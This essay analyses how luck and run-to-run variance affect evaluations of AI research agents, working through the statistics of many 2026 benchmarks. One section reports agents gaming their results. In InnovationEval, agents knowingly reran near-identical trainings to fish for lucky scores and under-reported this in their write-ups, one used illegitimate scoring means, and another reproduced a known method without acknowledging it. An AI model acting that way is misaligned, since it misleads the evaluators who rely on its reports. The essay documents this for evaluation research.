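| ATAT (classifying astronomical events) | 0.8, 0.5, 0.9, −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| DART-Eval (predicting DNA activity) | 6.1, 5.8, 6.4, 6.2 | 6.1 | 0.3 |
| TIDMAD (cleaning dark-matter signals) | 7.4, 7.7, 7.1, 7.8 | 7.5 | 0.3 |
| CheMixHub (properties of mixtures) | 11.9, 12.4, 10.7, 11.3 | 11.6 | 0.7 |
| Mars-Bench (images of Mars) | 46.4, 45.1, 47.6, 44.3 | 45.9 | 1.5 |
| PFDelta (power flow in electricity grids) | 64.4, 65.3, 32.5, 29.4 | 47.9 | 19.6 |

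Mars-Bench and PFDelta have similar averages, but the standard deviation on PFDelta is 13 times as large. On Mars-Bench, most of the gain came from replacing the base network with a stronger one, which the agent did every time. On PFDelta, the agent had to add the physical error that the benchmark measures to the quantity the network learns to minimise. It thought of this in two of the four runs. Those two runs scored within about three points of each other, as did the other two, so almost all the spread comes from whether the agent had the idea. As in the invented example of two branches, three runs could all include the idea, or all miss it, and show almost no spread.

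The main results in *Automating ML for Science* use a single PFDelta run for Claude Opus 4.6, which happened to be one of the successful ones. Across 20 benchmarks, Opus averaged a 10.4 percent improvement and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 9.6 percent. With either of the weaker PFDelta runs instead, Opus would have averaged below 9 percent and Sonnet would have come first. The paper explicitly declines to rank agents by these averages because of the variation between runs.

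The contrast between engineering and insight is plausible, but it rests on only one benchmark where the gains came from insight, and the researchers classified the gains after seeing them. It also suggests refining the idea that spread depends on difficulty, because even a large improvement can be routine for a model that already knows the method. A task is at the edge of a model's ability when success depends on an idea the model has only some of the time. Almost all models in the speedrun found the same winning ideas, so a split as sharp as PFDelta's is less likely there, although runs could still find the ideas at different times.

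### Separating the task from the luck

*FIRE-Bench* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested four agents on 30 tasks, with three runs per task. In each task, the agent tries to rediscover a finding from a published study of language models. It receives the research question, designs and runs its own experiments, and writes a conclusion. A language model then splits the conclusion and the published finding into single claims and compares them. The F1 score, from 0 to 100, combines the share of the agent's claims that are correct with the share of the published claims that the agent recovered.

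Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest average, 46.7, but its runs varied widely. On one task it scored 66.7 with a standard deviation of 47.1. Two runs scoring 100 and one scoring 0 would give these figures if the standard deviation formula divides by three, the number of runs. The usual formula for a sample divides by two, one less than the number of runs, and would give 57.7. If Wang and colleagues divided by three throughout, all their run-to-run standard deviations are about 18 percent too low. Some of the spread may also come from the language model that judges the claims.

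The typical ratio of the standard deviation to the average was 0.37 for Claude Code and above 0.6 for the two agents that used the OpenHands harness. The weaker agents' ratios are higher partly because their averages are lower. A standard deviation of 17 points is 36 percent of Claude Code's average and 53 percent of the lowest agent's average of 31.9. On a task about racial bias in medicine, two agents scored zero in all three runs, so their scores had no spread, as Cai and colleagues would predict for a task beyond an agent's ability.

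Wang and colleagues report Claude Code's overall result as 46.7 ± 23.4, calculated over all tasks and runs. This figure can mix two kinds of variation, because some tasks are easier than others and the same task can also go well or badly. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which Mustahsan and colleagues apply to AI agents in their December 2025 paper on agentic evaluations, separates the two:

ICC = variance between tasks/(variance between tasks + variance between repeats)

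An ICC near 1 means an agent's score depends almost entirely on which task it gets. If the ICC is near 0, repeats of one task differ about as much as runs of different tasks.

Suppose one agent attempts three tasks twice each and scores 20 and 30 on the first, 45 and 55 on the second, and 70 and 80 on the third. The variance between repeats is 50 on every task. The task averages are 25, 50 and 75, with a variance of 625. Each average comes from two runs, so run-to-run variation contributes 50/2 = 25 of that, which leaves a variance between tasks of 600. The ICC is 600/(600 + 50), or 0.92.

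A second agent scores 0 and 50 on the first task, 25 and 75 on the second, and 50 and 100 on the third. Its task averages are also 25, 50 and 75, but the variance between repeats of the same task is 1,250. Luck alone would give the averages a variance of 625, which equals their observed variance, so the ICC is 0. A report that listed only the averages would make the two agents look identical.

Estimating the ICC well takes many repeats. Mustahsan and colleagues use 64 trials. If scores follow a bell curve, 64 repeats of one task give its standard deviation to within about 9 percent, while three repeats give it to within about 50 percent. For a task that an agent passes half the time, the standard error of the pass rate is 6 percentage points with 64 trials and 29 points with three trials. Studies with few repeats can partly compensate by pooling many tasks, as the section on benchmarks explains.

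The ICC also depends on the choice of tasks. Adding very easy and very hard tasks increases the variance between tasks and raises the ICC, even if the agent is no more consistent. An ICC from one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of the agent's consistency on another.

The same formula, applied to models instead of tasks, measures how well a single run separates the models. In the flight-delay study, differences between the six combinations account for less than a tenth of the variance among single runs. For the speedrun at 24 hours, the earlier estimates imply a higher ICC, about 0.58 if σ is 48 steps and 0.45 if it is 57. The speedrun's models range from very weak to very strong, so a few runs can tell the extremes apart. The flight-delay result, that a few runs can't rank the contenders, therefore doesn't transfer directly to Prime Intellect's list. The flight-delay study is still the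 better guide for neighbours on the list, whose differences are small compared with σ.

### From hours to days

Most of these measurements come from runs much shorter than Prime Intellect's. The flight-delay runs took a couple of hours, most *FIRE-Bench* runs took less than one hour, and the repeated runs in *Automating ML for Science* took 12 hours. Wang and colleagues also did most of their work in August 2025, with models a year older than those in the speedrun. Applying any of these spreads to a run of several days is an extrapolation.

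Cai and colleagues repeated multi-day runs, but with only one model per task, so their data can't show whether the spread between runs is larger than the difference between two models. Prime Intellect compared many models but had no repeats after the first day. None of these experiments repeated multi-day runs of several models on the same task.

Three-day runs in *Automating ML for Science*, none of them repeated, suggest that luck can still matter late in a run. On a harder version of the power-grid task, Codex with GPT-5.4 spent its first 24 hours on routine changes. It then tried the idea that decided the result, using the network's prediction as the starting point for a conventional solver, and reduced the error by 99.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 did most of its exploring in the first 12 hours, spent the rest of the time tuning, and reduced the error by 88 percent.

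More time does not guarantee that an agent will find such an idea. On a task to forecast the carbon stored in forests, Claude Opus 4.6 redesigned the network during a 12-hour run and cut the error by 35 percent. In a three-day run with the same added instructions on how to plan research, it did not find that design and cut the error by only 9 percent.

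## Case studies with one or a few runs

Three studies from the second half of 2026 gave frontier agents long research tasks with almost no replicates, so they cannot measure the spread between runs. The researchers instead checked each result closely and read the record of how the agent reached it.

### What a percentage point costs

METR (2026) ran six models once each on the original form of the nanoGPT speedrun, in which the shortest training time wins. The agents started from record number 78, set in March 2026, which takes 85.56 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000 over five days and had 32 H100 GPUs, enough to run several experiments at once. Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs.

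Small gains on such a well-tuned program are hard to interpret, so METR compared them with the cost of human work. Two prolific contributors recalled spending about 140 hours on six records that together cut training time by 9.8 percent. From this and other estimates, METR concluded that people need about 16 hours to cut training time by 1 percent, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour.

An agent's "expenditure horizon" is the budget at which the agent and a person would achieve the same gain. The agent achieves more than the person on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. Opus 4.8 had a horizon of $3,300, at which it had gained about 1.3 percent, the same as a person would have. GPT-5.5 had a horizon of $2,300. By the end of their runs, Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.5 percent and GPT-5.5 about 1 percent. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 also appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared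 when METR timed the programs again.

METR draws an error band around each agent's results by resampling the timings, so the band covers errors in the timings but not the chance that a second run of the same model would find different improvements. A single change, a shorter schedule that gives more of the training to its last stage, supplied 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points of Opus 4.8's gain. If Opus 4.8 found this change in only half its runs, that alone would give a standard deviation between runs (σ) of 0.3 to 0.4 points. Its half-point lead over GPT-5.5 would exceed the 95 percent margin for two single runs only if σ were below 0.18 points.

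The horizons also depend on the price of human work, which METR considers very uncertain. If a 1 percent gain cost people $10,000, the horizons would be $14,400 for Opus 4.8 and $9,400 for GPT-5.5. If it cost $1,000, they would fall to $120 for Opus 4.8 and $160 for GPT-5.5, putting GPT-5.5 slightly ahead.

METR also notes that the study covers agents working alone, not people working with agents, and that its harness probably wasted money on experiments. It adds that nobody outside OpenAI and Anthropic knows whether those companies trained their models on this contest. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that the study leaves out Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5, three of the models in Prime Intellect's experiment.

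### How an agent inflates its own score

An agent that tests many variants and keeps the one that scores highest inflates its own score, much as an evaluator does by reporting the best of several runs. How much it inflates the score depends on the number of variants and the noise in the measurements.

GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants in its speedrun, mostly combinations of a few settings. Suppose all 650 were equally fast and a single timing had a standard deviation of 0.3 percent (an invented figure). If each variant were timed once, the one with the fastest timing would appear, on average, 3.1 standard deviations, or 0.9 percent, faster than it really was. That is almost as large as GPT-5.5's real gain. Averaging eight timings of each variant would reduce this error to about 0.3 percent.

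Timing the chosen variant again removes the inflation because the luck that got it chosen does not carry over. The new timings are as likely to be unlucky as lucky, so their average is an unbiased estimate of the variant's speed. Including the old timings would keep some of the original luck in the average.

METR re-timed every program reported as progress, and the best three for every $500 spent, at least 40 times each. If each timing has the invented noise of 0.3 percent, the average of 40 timings has a standard error of 0.05 percent. METR then selected a second time by using the best of the re-measured results. If it chose among 60 equally fast programs, the winner would still look about 0.1 percent too fast, which is far less than the gains of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

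The starting program also needs to be timed again. In one official submission to the contest, the previous record was listed as 86.10 seconds, but the same program took 86.74 seconds on the contributor's machine. That 0.7 percent difference is about half of Opus 4.8's total gain. The contest therefore credits only the improvement over a baseline that the contributor has retimed.

Repeating a measurement does not show whether an improvement is useful elsewhere. GPT-5.5 froze part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. This did shorten training, so the gain also appeared in the new timings, but the contest's maintainer rejected the change as a brittle trick. He estimated that about 60 percent of Opus 4.8's gain and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's came from changes he would accept, which leaves gains of about 0.9 and 0.5 percent.

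### A published method the agents had not seen

The agents in InnovationEval, a test by the research organisation Epoch AI, knowingly did this kind of selection. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 GPU-hours to invent a post-training technique, a way to improve a language model after its main training. The agents had no internet access and had to beat a strong existing method. Epoch AI then compared their results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the SDPO paper.

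Neither Fable 5 nor Sol came close to matching SDPO. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower, and Sol had also raised its score by means that Owen and Bye considered illegitimate. With only the legitimate part of the method, and at similar training times, Sol achieved 15 percent of SDPO's gain. Even that seems to have come from copying older methods that Sol had access to.

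They did not count repeated training runs. When the agents stopped making progress, they repeatedly ran nearly identical trainings, which gave a useless method more chances of a lucky score. The transcripts show that both agents knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention its own at all.

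An evaluator who read only the two write-ups would have recorded two successes. Owen and Bye excluded the reruns, which requires reading the transcripts. An evaluator could also train the agent's method and the baseline the same number of times on new seeds and compare the averages. This removes the advantage gained from the reruns, whether or not the agent reports them.

Owen and Bye discuss one method from each model in this main test and don't report the spread between runs. The 15 percent figure is a best-of-n score if either model had several attempts. With only one attempt, a second might have reached 0 or 40 percent. The change from 35 to 15 percent also shows how much a result can depend on the scoring rule.

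Owen and Bye also tested models that knew the answer. GPT-6 Astra's training data probably included the SDPO paper, and it achieved the highest score by rebuilding part of the method without acknowledging it. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several negative results. No model that knew the paper or was given it matched the paper's result. Owen and Bye conclude that both having an idea and carrying it out are bottlenecks.

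This makes the main result more convincing, because the agents didn't fail only because they missed one idea. But all these tests concern a single technique, and a different one might have been easier. Owen and Bye describe their results as early and plan to repeat the test with other papers. This one task is not enough to support their broader conclusion that AI is far from automating AI research.

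### Two unpublished research questions

Fable 5.1 abandoned a method that other researchers had already shown to work. The same weakness is prominent in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The paper calls this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the original researchers without seeing their answer. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given unfamiliar kinds of data.

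The two main runs used Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose harness. Each agent had $3,000 to spend on the model, separate GPU credits, web access, and five days, later extended to six. The original authors graded the agent's paper from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The paper on personas received a 2 and the paper on tables a 1. According to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*, the agents spent only $1,130 and $1,235 of their model budgets.

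Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that these agents had inflated their results. The agents started with attractive claims and withdrew them when the evidence went the other way, but that evidence was often too weak to justify withdrawing them. The agent working on tables discarded six approaches within 14 hours and then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on one method after five hours.

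Noise can make an agent reject a good idea as well as accept a bad one. Suppose an idea truly improves a score by one standard deviation of a single measurement. If the agent measures the idea and the baseline once each, the idea will look worse 24 percent of the time. Dropping every idea that fails its first test therefore lowers the final score. An evaluator can measure the final result again to correct the inflation that comes from keeping the best-looking variant, but can't correct for the good ideas the agent dropped, because they aren't in that result.

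The agents were less careful with reviews of their papers. They could consult several AI reviewers. Their own reviewing subagent never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, but one outside tool recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave the tool's verdict too much weight and cited it in their final reports, which is another case of choosing the most favourable of several noisy measurements.

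To check whether OpenClaw had caused the first failure, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own harness. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, whereas the Opus agents had left more than half unspent. But like them, it ran experiments that were too small, found nothing new and reported a negative result. Since the model and the harness both changed, the run can't separate their effects, but the second failure makes it less likely that the first was peculiar to OpenClaw or Opus.

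Kirgis and colleagues draw some of their smaller conclusions from less evidence. Two earlier pilot runs without the model's reasoning mode produced much worse papers, which they take as a sign that reasoning helps. It probably does, but they also changed the agents' instructions after the pilots and ran each question only once in each condition. They also argue that a software fault did little harm, because it forced 14 restarts in one run and five in the other, yet both papers had similar flaws. But the runs were on different questions and both grades were near the bottom of the scale, so the comparison could hardly have revealed any harm.

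Fable 5 made a similar error when asked to improve the harness using the records of the pilot runs. It made broad changes based on a single run, and none of them seemed to solve the main problems.

Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their study had five runs in all, including the pilots. They also acknowledge that the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay by members of the same team, calls the findings tentative. It also notes that its authors are known for a particular position on self-improving AI and would like people who disagree with them to join the core team in future.

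### What one success or one failure proves

A single verified success proves that a model can do something. Before the shadow evaluations, nine of eleven collaborators who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix. The agents then reviewed the literature, repaired their GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments, with human help on only one fault in the harness. Two runs were enough to show that the prediction did not hold in general. Similarly, METR's one run of Opus 4.8 is good evidence that the model can speed up an already heavily optimised program.

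Verification has to rule out solutions recalled from training data as well as lucky measurements. METR first tried starting its agents from a record set in 2024, but Opus 4.7's output included a plan to apply "known speedrun improvements" from later records. METR did not use those runs as evidence. It found no sign that any of its models could recall the records after number 78, although Opus 4.8's training data extended past the date of that record.

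The number of attempts matters too, especially when verification is unreliable. Some developers have submitted AI-written papers to conferences and reported an acceptance as a success. Kirgis and colleagues object that a developer can submit many papers and mention only those accepted. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. If a weak paper has a 10 percent chance of acceptance, a developer who submits 20 such papers has an 88 percent chance of at least one acceptance to report.

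A single success or failure is weak evidence of a model's success rate, even when the success is genuine. If a model succeeds with probability p on each run, it will fail n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. When all n runs fail, setting this probability to 5 percent and solving for p gives an upper limit on the success rate with 95 percent confidence. The same reasoning gives a lower limit when every run succeeds.

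| Runs | Highest plausible success rate if all fail | Lowest plausible success rate if all succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 5% |
| 2 | 78% | 22% |
| 3 | 63% | 37% |
| 5 | 45% | 55% |
| 10 | 26% | 74% |

GPT-5 could therefore have failed to speed up the program even if it would succeed in most runs. The two rejected papers are not much stronger evidence. The median collaborator surveyed by Kirgis and colleagues had put the chance of a weak accept or better at 30 percent. If each paper had that chance, both would fall short 49 percent of the time, so the result gives little reason to revise the estimate.

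These limits take into account only whether each run succeeded, but the researchers know more than that. Both agent-written papers fell far short of acceptance, and similar mistakes appear in the records of every run. If the agents fail because they habitually drop ideas too early, more runs would probably end the same way. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on how well the researchers identified the cause. Kirgis and colleagues listed the failures they found by reading the records, and they acknowledge that they may have noticed the failures they expected more readily. Their collaborators still disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or became locked into their first approach.

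Ranking models is harder than showing that one of them can do a task. If two models each succeed half the time and each is run once, the first will succeed and the second will fail in a quarter of such experiments. Even when every run of one model beats every run of the other, as in the earlier comparison of Opus 5 with Sonnet 5, three runs of each are weak evidence. Two equally good models would produce such a split 10 percent of the time with three runs of each, and 3 percent of the time with four.

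Single runs of several models can suggest a trend. Of the five models that The Decoder names from METR's study, the two oldest, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, are the two whose gains vanished. If age made no difference, both failures would fall on the two oldest models one time in ten. This is modest evidence that newer models are better at the task, but it doesn't show which of the newer ones is best.

Agreement between separate studies also adds a little evidence for a ranking. Opus 4.8 finished ahead of GPT-5.5 in both METR's speedrun and Prime Intellect's. But if the two models were equally good, the two studies would still agree half the time by chance. The two speedruns also reward different things.

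## Benchmarks that spread a few runs over many tasks

Fable 5 spent 8.7 days on one speedrun. In that time, the same machine could have done 17 twelve-hour runs, each on a different research problem. Good luck on one problem would partly cancel bad luck on another, as in a test with 500 questions. Several groups built benchmarks on this principle in 2026. Most of these benchmarks run each model one to three times per task and report its average over all tasks.

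### The error of an average over tasks

The two kinds of variation that the intraclass correlation separates both affect such an average. A model's long-run scores differ from task to task, with a standard deviation σ_task, and repeated runs of one task differ, with a standard deviation σ_run. For T tasks with R runs each, the standard error of the model's average is

√(σ_task²/T + σ_run²/(TR))

The first term reflects chance in which tasks the benchmark includes, and the second reflects chance within the runs. The formula assumes the tasks are independent samples of the work the evaluator cares about. Fifteen variants of one programming problem would amount to far fewer than 15 independent tasks.

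In a hypothetical example where σ_task is 0.30 and σ_run is 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, twelve tasks with one run each give a standard error of 0.104. Using 12 more runs to repeat every task once lowers the error to 0.096, while using them on 12 new tasks lowers it to 0.074. No number of repeats of the original 12 tasks would lower it below 0.087.

New tasks win whenever they cost no more than repeats. The total number of runs, TR, fixes the second term however the evaluator spreads them, and the first term shrinks only when T grows. Repeats become worthwhile when tasks are expensive to write. The most efficient number of runs per task is roughly

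R = (σ_run/σ_task) · √(cost of a task per model/cost of a run)

*BixBench3* (Koch, 2026), a computational biology benchmark, tested 13 models at an average of $43 per attempt. If a task cost $5,000 to write and check (an invented figure), that would be $385 per model when split across the 13, and the formula would recommend two runs per task.

A broad benchmark also lets an evaluator estimate the standard error with only one run per task. The standard deviation of the task scores already includes both σ_task and σ_run, so dividing it by √T gives the standard error, even though the evaluator cannot separate the two. An evaluator can therefore estimate the error from single runs on 20 tasks, but not from Fable 5's single long run.

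If an evaluator cares only about the tasks in the benchmark, the first term disappears and only run-to-run variation remains. A lead that is reliable on those tasks can still reverse on a new set of similar tasks.

### Two models on the same tasks

When two models attempt the same tasks, the evaluator can subtract their scores task by task, as Miller recommends for questions, and most of the difficulty they share drops out. What remains is the luck of both models' runs and the variation in the true gap from one task to the next, σ_gap. The standard error of the average difference is

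√(σ_gap²/T + 2σ_run²/(TR))

Suppose two models average 0.60 and 0.51 over 36 tasks with three runs each. With the values above, each average has a 95 percent margin of 0.11, so the intervals run from 0.49 to 0.71 and from 0.40 to 0.62. If σ_gap is 0.13, the margin on the difference is only 0.07, and the interval for the lead runs from 0.02 to 0.16. The first model is then probably better, even though many readers would call the result a tie because the two models' intervals overlap so much.

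Subtracting one model's scores from another's does not remove the random variation between runs, so repeated runs matter more for comparing two models than for scoring one. In the cost example, the most efficient number of runs per task would rise from two to between six and seven.

### Thirty-six tasks with three runs each

*AUTOLAB* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 36 tasks, running each model three times on each task. The agent starts each task with a correct but slow or weak program and has 2 to 12 hours to improve it. The tasks cover system optimisation (15), puzzles (10), model development (7) and GPU programming (4). A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting program, and 1 is the maximum.

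The main results table lists each model's average and best-of-three scores, without confidence intervals. Dividing the difference between the two scores by 0.85, the bell-curve figure given earlier, gives a rough estimate of σ_run. The table below does this for the five models with the highest averages. Its last column shows each model's win rate in task-by-task comparisons with other models, counting a tie as half a win.

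| Model | Average | Best of three | Estimated σ_run | Error from run luck | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.11 | 0.010 | 62% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.17 | 0.016 | 62% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.15 | 0.015 | 53% |
| GLM-5 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.14 | 0.014 | 57% |

Opus 4.6 leads Gemini 3.1 Pro by 0.18, with a 95 percent margin of error of about 0.03 from run-to-run variation. The true margin is probably wider, because Xu and colleagues inspected 302 runs that scored zero, and scores with such failures don't follow the normal distribution that this conversion assumes. If a model solves an all-or-nothing task 80 percent of the time, the real spread is about 1.8 times the converted estimate. But even if the margin were twice as wide, Opus would still clearly lead on these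 tasks. Its lead should also hold on similar tasks, since it leads Gemini in all four categories. The lead would be in doubt only if the standard deviation of the task-by-task differences exceeded 0.53, which is very large on this scale.

The order of the next four models is much less certain. Gemini leads Kimi K2.6 by 0.04, just outside the margin of error for run-to-run variation. But it trails Kimi in three of the four categories and leads overall only because of the puzzles, where it scores 0.72 to Kimi's 0.48. If there were five puzzles instead of ten, with the same average scores, the two models would be almost level. A lead of 0.04 would be significant only if the task-by-task gap had a standard deviation below 0.118, and the differences between categories alone bring it to about 0.125. Kimi also wins as large a share of its comparisons as Gemini does.

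*Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the same 36 tasks, again with three runs per model on each task, for 756 runs in total. It reports that Claude Opus 4.7 leads with an average of 0.739, and it calls the next three models, GLM-5.2 (about 0.68), GPT-5.5 (0.663) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (0.652), "a compact second tier". These three averages lie within 0.029 of each other.

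The same conversion from best scores gives a run-luck margin of about 0.02, well below the 0.058 gap between Opus and GLM, so Opus is ahead on these 36 tasks. It might not be ahead on new tasks, because the gap would be significant only if the task-by-task differences had a standard deviation below 0.17. In the invented example above, with σ_gap at 0.13 and three runs per task, that standard deviation is 0.21, which is too high.

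Within the second tier, GLM leads Gemini by about 0.03, with a margin of error of 0.03. The true lead could be anywhere from about zero to 0.06, and 0.06 would be as large as the gap between GLM and Opus. The data are compatible with a tier, but also with four fairly evenly spaced models.

Li and colleagues draw a firmer conclusion about consistency. The strongest and weakest models differ by 0.237 in average score but by only 0.122 in best-of-three score. If the same model is last on both measures, its run-to-run standard deviation (σ_run) is about 0.20, compared with 0.06 for Opus. A table of best runs, like Prime Intellect's, would show only about half of the difference in average score between those two models.

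Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 0.50 in AutoLab and 0.652 in the later study by Li and colleagues, on the same tasks and with the same time limits. AutoLab used the Terminus 2 harness, while Li and colleagues used Claude Code and told agents to keep a journal of their experiments. Changes to the tasks or the provider's model may also have contributed to the gap. The difference of 0.15 is five times the width of the second tier and far more than chance variation between runs could explain.

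### Longer runs and what they cost

AutoLab's runs were short compared with the speedrun's. Its main evaluation took 2,544 hours in total, or at most about two hours per run, partly because many agents stopped early. Two other benchmarks let agents work longer.

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) has 134 tasks, ranging from scientific data analysis to machine-checked proofs and computer games. Five models each did three 12-hour runs of every task, or 4,824 hours per model. That is enough time for 23 runs as long as Fable 5's, though few of the tasks are likely to need eight GPUs.

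The progress of single runs was erratic, with long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and occasional setbacks. But when ByteDance Seed averaged a model's best score so far over all 134 tasks, the result was a smooth curve:

S(t) = S_max/(1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here t is the time elapsed, S_max is the ceiling the curve approaches, t_mid is the time when it reaches half that ceiling, and β controls its steepness. The fit explains at least 99.7 percent of the variation over time for every model, and its error falls steadily as the average includes more tasks.

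That figure does not measure the precision of the scores. All the points on a curve come from the same runs, and a best score so far can never fall, so a curve can be smooth even if its overall height is far off. A second set of 134 tasks could move the whole curve up or down.

BixBench3 asks agents to reproduce the analyses of 20 published biology studies from the raw data. Attempts took 6.8 hours on average, and the longest ran 24 hours and cost $525. The score is the share of result files, such as tables of gene activity, that match the published ones. Koch counts 1,794 graded files, or 138 for each of 13 models, so each model appears to have attempted each task once.

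GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 0.48, followed by Kimi K3 with 0.47 and GLM 5.2 and Opus 4.8 with 0.46 each. With 20 tasks, a lead of 0.02 is significant only if the task-by-task differences have a standard deviation below 0.043. The real differences vary more than that. GLM 5.2 finished 0.02 ahead of GPT-5.5, but on one task about gene regulation in fruit flies it scored 0.5 to GPT-5.5's 0.25. Even if GLM 5.2's lead had been identical on the other 19 tasks, its overall lead would be about 1.7 standard errors, below the 2.1 needed for significance with 20 tasks.

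| Study | Tasks | Models | Runs per model and task | Length of a run | Reported total or cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 36 | 17 | 3 | Limit of 2–12 hours | 2,544 hours |
| Li and colleagues | 36 | 7 | 3 | Limit of 2–12 hours | About $100,000 for models, including further experiments |
| ByteDance Seed | 134 | 5 | 3 | 12 hours, some up to 72 | About 38,000 hours |
| Koch | 20 | 13 | 1 | 6.8 hours on average | $43 per run |

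At the average cost per run, BixBench3's 260 runs come to about $11,000, compared with $9,170 in rental for a single eight-day speedrun. The 108 runs of Opus 4.7 in *Beyond Final Scores* would cost about $9,700 in tokens, at $89.90 each. A broad benchmark can therefore produce an average with a known error for roughly the price of one long run, but the agents' work on each problem doesn't extend into a second day.

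Coverage shrinks quickly as runs get longer. ByteDance Seed extended its runs to 28 hours on 80 tasks with four models, and to 72 hours on 18 tasks with two models. By the formula, the standard error with 18 tasks is about 2.7 times as large as with 134, all else equal.

### Rankings that change with the budget

A model that starts fast can outscore another on a short benchmark but fall behind it on a long one. Suppose two models follow ByteDance Seed's curve with β = 1. Model A has a ceiling of 60 points and reaches half of it in two hours, while model B has a ceiling of 80 and takes five hours to reach half. After three hours, A leads by 36 points to 30. They are tied at seven hours, and after 24 hours B leads by 66 to 55. Each result is correct for its time limit, and more replicates would confirm it.

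Bespoke Labs' *AutoResearchExam*, published in September 2026, shows such a reversal among leading models. Its 29 machine-learning tasks last 24 hours each. The agent sees a validation score after every submission, and the benchmark separately scores its best submission on hidden test data. GPT-6 Astra often starts with a strong solution and has the higher score on the hidden data for about three hours. After that, Fable 5.1 is ahead on average.

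The leaderboard uses the average of the hidden score over time, which Bespoke Labs calls the area under the AutoResearch curve, rather than the final score. An agent that holds 0.2 for six hours and 0.6 for the remaining 18 gets (0.2 · 6 + 0.6 · 18)/24, or 0.5. This measure rewards early progress, so an agent that falls behind early takes longer to overtake its rival on the average than on the score. In the example of models A and B, B has the better score from hour seven but the better average only from about hour 15. Fable 5.1 leads narrowly on the average by hour 22, long after it began to lead on the score. Either model could therefore come first, depending on when the evaluator ends the run and which measure they use.

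In the speedrun, the gap between Fable 5 and Opus 5 grew from 35 steps after a day to 194 at the end of their runs, which were of unequal length. If their curves have different shapes, one-day replicates would not show which tier Opus 5 belongs to after a week, however many were run.

Comparing models by money spent instead of hours can also change their order. In *Beyond Final Scores*, a run cost $16.50 on average with GPT-5.5 and $89.90 with Opus 4.7. The best of three GPT-5.5 runs, which together cost about $50, scores 0.772 on average, while a single Opus run averages 0.739. A buyer who can tell which run is best would therefore get a higher score for less money with GPT-5.5, although Opus leads on both the single-run average and the best of three.

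Researchers do not agree on whether one long run is better than several short ones. Cai and colleagues found that restarting usually beat continuing on their 13 tasks, while ByteDance Seed found that continuous experience did better than independent restarts. The tasks, models and harnesses all differ, so both results may be right. Even so, the conflicting results make it risky to predict a model's eight-day score from several one-day scores.

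### Time horizons when long tasks are scarce

METR's time horizons summarise a model's results on many tasks in a single length of time. METR records how long people take on the tasks, then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve gives the model's predicted chance of success, which usually falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is 50 percent. It does not measure how long the agent itself works.

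Fitting the curve requires tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon. If a model solves nearly every task, only the few longest ones limit how high the estimate can go. Suppose a suite has five tasks longer than 16 hours and a model solves three of them. The 95 percent interval for its success rate on such tasks runs from 15 to 95 percent, so the horizon could be far below or far above their length.

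This happened to Claude Opus 4.6. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives METR's estimate as about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, and explains that the model solved some of the hardest problems in the suite. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that METR put the next record holder, Claude Mythos Preview, at roughly 16 hours in May, at the upper edge of METR's range, and warned that measurements at that level are noisy.

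The intervals seem realistic for earlier models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current version, Time Horizon 1.1, as the original method with a larger task suite. When METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models on the larger suite, most of the new values fell within the old intervals. This is a useful but partial check, because the two suites are not independent.

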